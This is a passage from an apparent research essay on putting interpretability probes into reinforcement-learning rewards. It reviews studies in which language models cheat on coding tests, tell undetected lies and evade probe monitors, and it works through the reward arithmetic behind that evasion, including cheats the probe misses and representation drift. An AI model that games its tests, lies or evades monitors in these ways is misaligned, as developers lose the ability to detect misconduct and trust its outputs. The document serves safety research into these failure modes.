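Fel and colleagues also put a probe's score into the reward for language models that could cheat at their tasks. Training suppressed the cheating. Letting gradients pass through the score badly damaged the original probe, though a new linear probe could still detect cheating. When they blocked those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable, as expected if the second term causes most of the damage.

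### Why cheats with low scores survive

Even when the gradient is blocked, training still selects among the answers a model already gives. A common policy-gradient method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, cheating always passes them, and the reward is the points earned minus the probe's score.

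| Answer | Passes the tests | Probe's score | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Honest, wrong | No | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Honest, wrong | No | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Cheat | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Cheat | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Cheat that the probe misses | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

The penalty makes the two obvious cheats less likely, but the missed cheat becomes more likely, almost as strongly as the correct answer.

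On a harder problem, the first answer might be wrong too. The average reward then falls from 0.3 to 0.13, and the cheat the probe missed earns 0.67 more than the average. One of the obvious cheats also earns slightly more than the average, while all three honest attempts earn less. Training with the same probe and penalty now teaches the model to cheat, because none of the sampled honest answers earned a high reward.

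Researchers have often succeeded when they deliberately trained models to evade monitors. These results show that evasion is possible, but not how often it would happen when developers are trying to prevent it.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach a model to correct its false claims. This is the Goodfire method whose reproduction set off the dispute on Twitter. The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Checking its claims properly is expensive, since the checker has to search the web. Prasad and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a limited number of answers, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the verdicts. Training then worked like this:

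1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides, in a separate context, whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A further probe scores the response. Retractions and corrections have separate probes.
4. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.

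Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This figure includes the effect of probes that ran alongside the finished model and chose among 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. The trained model alone accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points. The corrections directly contributed 13, and the remaining 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims without any training. Much of the improvement therefore came from using probes on a finished model, a practice that even opponents of training on internals accept.

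The trained model's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims.

The reward probes also still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among responses, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The rate of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same, although they made this comparison on only one training run. The probe that detects false claims still caught 56–61% of them in the trained model, but this result is less informative because that probe's score was never part of the reward.

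### What a frozen copy prevents

During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. The copy received the text that the trained model wrote, so its activations depended only on that text. This makes ∇p(z) zero in the equation above, and changes in the trained model's own activations can't raise its reward. Goodfire reports that this setup kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

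A frozen copy doesn't prevent a model from learning to write text that misleads the probe. It would give the missed cheat in the table the same low score, with the same effect on training. Prasad and colleagues tried to limit this by using simple probes and the ratings for readability and relevance. They conclude that correcting false claims was easier to learn than evading the probe in their experiment, but say this might change with more training.

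The trained model's activations can also drift away from those of the copy. This wouldn't affect the reward, but it could leave developers with a probe that works on the copy and not on the model they release. They would have to test for this, as Prasad and colleagues did.

Running the probe on a frozen copy also loses part of the benefit of reading internals. If a trained model answers honestly only because it has recognised a test, the copy's activations may not show this, since the copy receives only the answer. The probe then in effect monitors text, like monitors that read written reasoning. It may still work better than asking the model directly. When Prasad and colleagues chose among 256 responses, those selected by probe scores were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often than those selected by Gemma's own written grades.

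In an experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues compared a frozen copy of the probe with probes that they updated throughout training. At the same level of usefulness, the model trained with the frozen copy gave less harmful answers, and its activations remained easier to monitor. This gives some support to Nanda's doubts about retraining probes.

### A coding task with a cheat

Gemma got no extra reward for hiding a false claim, but *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) examines a task where undetected cheating increases the reward. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, had to solve programming problems. It received 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for formatting its code correctly. It could also cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests with its own version. Before training, it cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. After training with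 no monitor, it cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems.

The researchers then subtracted 3 points from the reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer, and did three training runs with each monitor. With a perfect monitor, the cheating rate stayed at about 0%. A probe worked equally well, although it was right only about 80% of the time during training. They also simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. With that monitor, cheating became common in one of the three runs and averaged 15% across them.

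They suggest that the probe may have detected and discouraged early steps towards cheating before the model found the full cheat. But with three runs per monitor, the difference between no failures and one could easily be due to chance.

The size of the penalty explains how a fairly accurate monitor can fail. Suppose a monitor misses a share m of cheats and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed at a rate h. With these rewards, and a cheat that always passes,

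average reward for cheating = 0.5 + 3m

average reward for honest work = 0.5 + 3h − 3f

Honest work therefore earns more reward only if h is greater than m + f. For the simulated monitor, m and f are both 0.1, so the model must solve more than 20% of problems honestly. Before training, it solved about 20%. A larger penalty would lower this threshold, but it would also punish honest answers more when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

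In the few runs where cheating took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, the monitor was a language model. The answers became unusually long, and the monitor was less accurate on long answers. Another run used the probe and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. By the end, the model was writing more comments in its code, some of which described the code incorrectly. The researchers treat both changes as tentative signs of evasion.

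### A larger follow-up

A follow-up with ten runs per setting was less encouraging. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the same model on the same cheat for twice as many steps. Their main probe read the model's current activations during training. They had trained this probe on examples from other tasks, since developers won't always know in advance how a model will cheat. Most runs that used the probe's score as a penalty still ended in cheating.

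Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the real monitors or better, even when the real ones had been equally accurate before training. The simulated mistakes were random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. A real probe misses particular kinds of answers, and training can make those kinds more common. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a penalty.

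Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on examples of this cheat from three earlier runs. It suppressed the cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, though, the probe became less reliable. Its scores, which range from 0 to 1, were 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's for the same text. Developers who looked only at behaviour would have missed this drop.

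### Drift during reinforcement learning

Comparing a probe's scores on the same text in the original and the trained model measures *representation drift*. Fel and colleagues point out that drift can happen without direct pressure, because every weight update can change the activations.

Drift can happen without a probe in the reward. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where writing the expected answer into the program was the best way to earn reward. General deception probes became much worse at recognising this cheat. Their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a cheat higher than an honest answer, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. A new probe trained on this cheat still reached an AUC of 1.00. The share of responses that called the cheat acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, so the models may have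 come to represent it as honest. Adding a probe penalty didn't increase the drift.

Wong and colleagues concluded instead that an ordinary penalty can cause drift. The model first learned cheats that the probe would have missed in the original model too, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. When they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, some runs still ended in cheating, but none showed drift. Learning to cheat was therefore not enough to cause the drift, so the penalty is a likely cause.

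The missing second term doesn't rule this out. Suppose an update makes a cheat more likely and, as a side effect, slightly lowers the probe's score on it. The cheat then earns more reward at the next step, so training reinforces it again. If the side effect had raised the score, the cheat would have earned less. Over many steps, changes that happen to lower the score could accumulate, even though no single update is directed at lowering it. This is only a possible explanation, since neither study traced individual updates.

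Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but tended to cause more drift. With the strongest kind, which rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs broke down, leaving the model giving only wrong answers.

### Lie detectors in preference training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave undetected lies the highest reward. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened to an app that, according to the background information, recommended unsuitable content to children.

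Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. They gave a truthful answer 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. This imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preferences based on these values.

With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended on the share of lies the detector caught, with a sharp change at around 70–75%. The model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%.

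This threshold is higher than the point values alone would suggest. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a typical lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever d is above one third. With d at 57%, a typical lie was worth only 0.29. The model must therefore have learned to tell lies that the detector missed more often than usual. Nearly all of its answers did score below the detector's threshold, although many still scored higher than truthful ones. A lower threshold would have exposed many of the lies, at the cost of more false alarms.

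The detector read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, as the reward probes in *Features as Rewards* did. The trained model must therefore have evaded it through the wording of its answers, so using a frozen copy is not enough to keep a model honest.

The second influence was the penalty for moving away from the original model, known as a *KL penalty*. If training with a KL penalty of strength β reaches its optimum, then for any two answers

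odds after training = odds before training × exp(ΔR/β)

where ΔR is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the original model tells one undetectable lie for every 1,000 truthful answers, and the lie is worth 1 point more. With β at 0.2, the model would end up telling that lie about 13% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would do so about 96% of the time. A modest change in the penalty can therefore make the difference between a mostly honest model and a mostly deceptive one.

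Cundy and Gleave saw a similar dependence when the detector caught about 70% of lies. With β below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. As β rose, the rate of lying fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

The training method also affected how often the model lied. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers written in advance, so the model can't try out its own lies and find which ones go undetected. With DPO, the model lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. But DPO usually produces somewhat weaker models than methods that let a model learn from its own answers, so developers may not want to give up those methods.

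### How easily the model could find an honest answer

Arike's proposed conditions for using internals include an honest way to earn a high reward. The table compares the experiments on this point.

| Task | Could the model earn a high reward honestly? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting false claims | Yes, since it could always retract a claim | Fewer false claims, and the probes still worked |
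| Answering from background information | Yes, but an undetected lie earned more | Honest or deceptive, depending on the detector, the KL penalty and the training method |
| Hard coding problems | Only sometimes, since it solved about 20% at first | Most runs with a penalty from the general probe ended in cheating |
| Writing detailed biographies | Only partly, since invented details also raised the reward | The best method with a probe reduced invention by about 9 points |

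The biographies come from Wong and colleagues' follow-up, which, like *Features as Rewards*, used probes against made-up facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Gemma could always earn a reward by withdrawing a doubtful claim, whereas the biography reward counted facts. The biography probe was also weak, catching only about 30% of the made-up facts that appeared during training. With a strong language model as the monitor, the best method reduced invention by about 86 points, so the incentive to invent facts didn't make the problem unsolvable.

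The experiments in the table can't show that the honest option caused the different results, because they differ in too many other ways, such as whether the probe reads a frozen copy or the current model. Wong and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing only the difficulty of the coding problems. Without a monitor, all runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where the model initially solved 49% of the problems. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easier set, and monitored runs followed the same pattern. When most honest answers pass the tests, a cheating answer's reward is barely above the group's average, so training reinforces cheating less.

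An honest option therefore helps but is not enough. Most unmonitored runs on the easier problems still ended in cheating, and Llama could always have told the truth. Honest answers must also keep earning as much reward as undetected misconduct while the model learns what escapes detection.

### A test on larger models

These models had at most 12 billion parameters, except in some of Fel and colleagues' experiments. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between one and eight billion parameters. They expect size to have opposing effects, because lie detectors work better on larger models, but larger reward models need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Developers train modern reasoning models with weaker KL penalties, which reduces one of the protections.

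A decisive test would train several sizes of one model family, up to the most capable available, on coding problems where hidden tests identify every cheat. For each size, researchers would vary the strength of the KL penalty and the honest success rate, for example 10%, 30% and 60%. The probe would score activations from the current model in some runs and from a frozen copy in others, and no gradients would pass through the probe. Its initial rates of missed cheats and false alarms should be the same at every size, so that a larger model doesn't look safer only because its probe was better.

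The most important quantity to track would be m, the share of cheats that the probe misses. Honest work earns more reward than cheating as long as h exceeds m + f, so training becomes a problem if it raises m above h − f. The encouraging results from small models would extend to the largest ones if m stayed low there whenever honest solutions were common. But if m rose faster as models grew, even when honest solutions were common, the small-model results would be falsely reassuring.

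As before, scoring the final texts with the original model would separate new kinds of cheats from drift. New probes would show whether the cheating was still readable. Each setting would need at least ten runs, because three were too few to distinguish a good probe from a lucky one. The runs should also continue long after the cheating rate seems to have settled, since drift appeared in Wong and colleagues' runs only after cheating was common.
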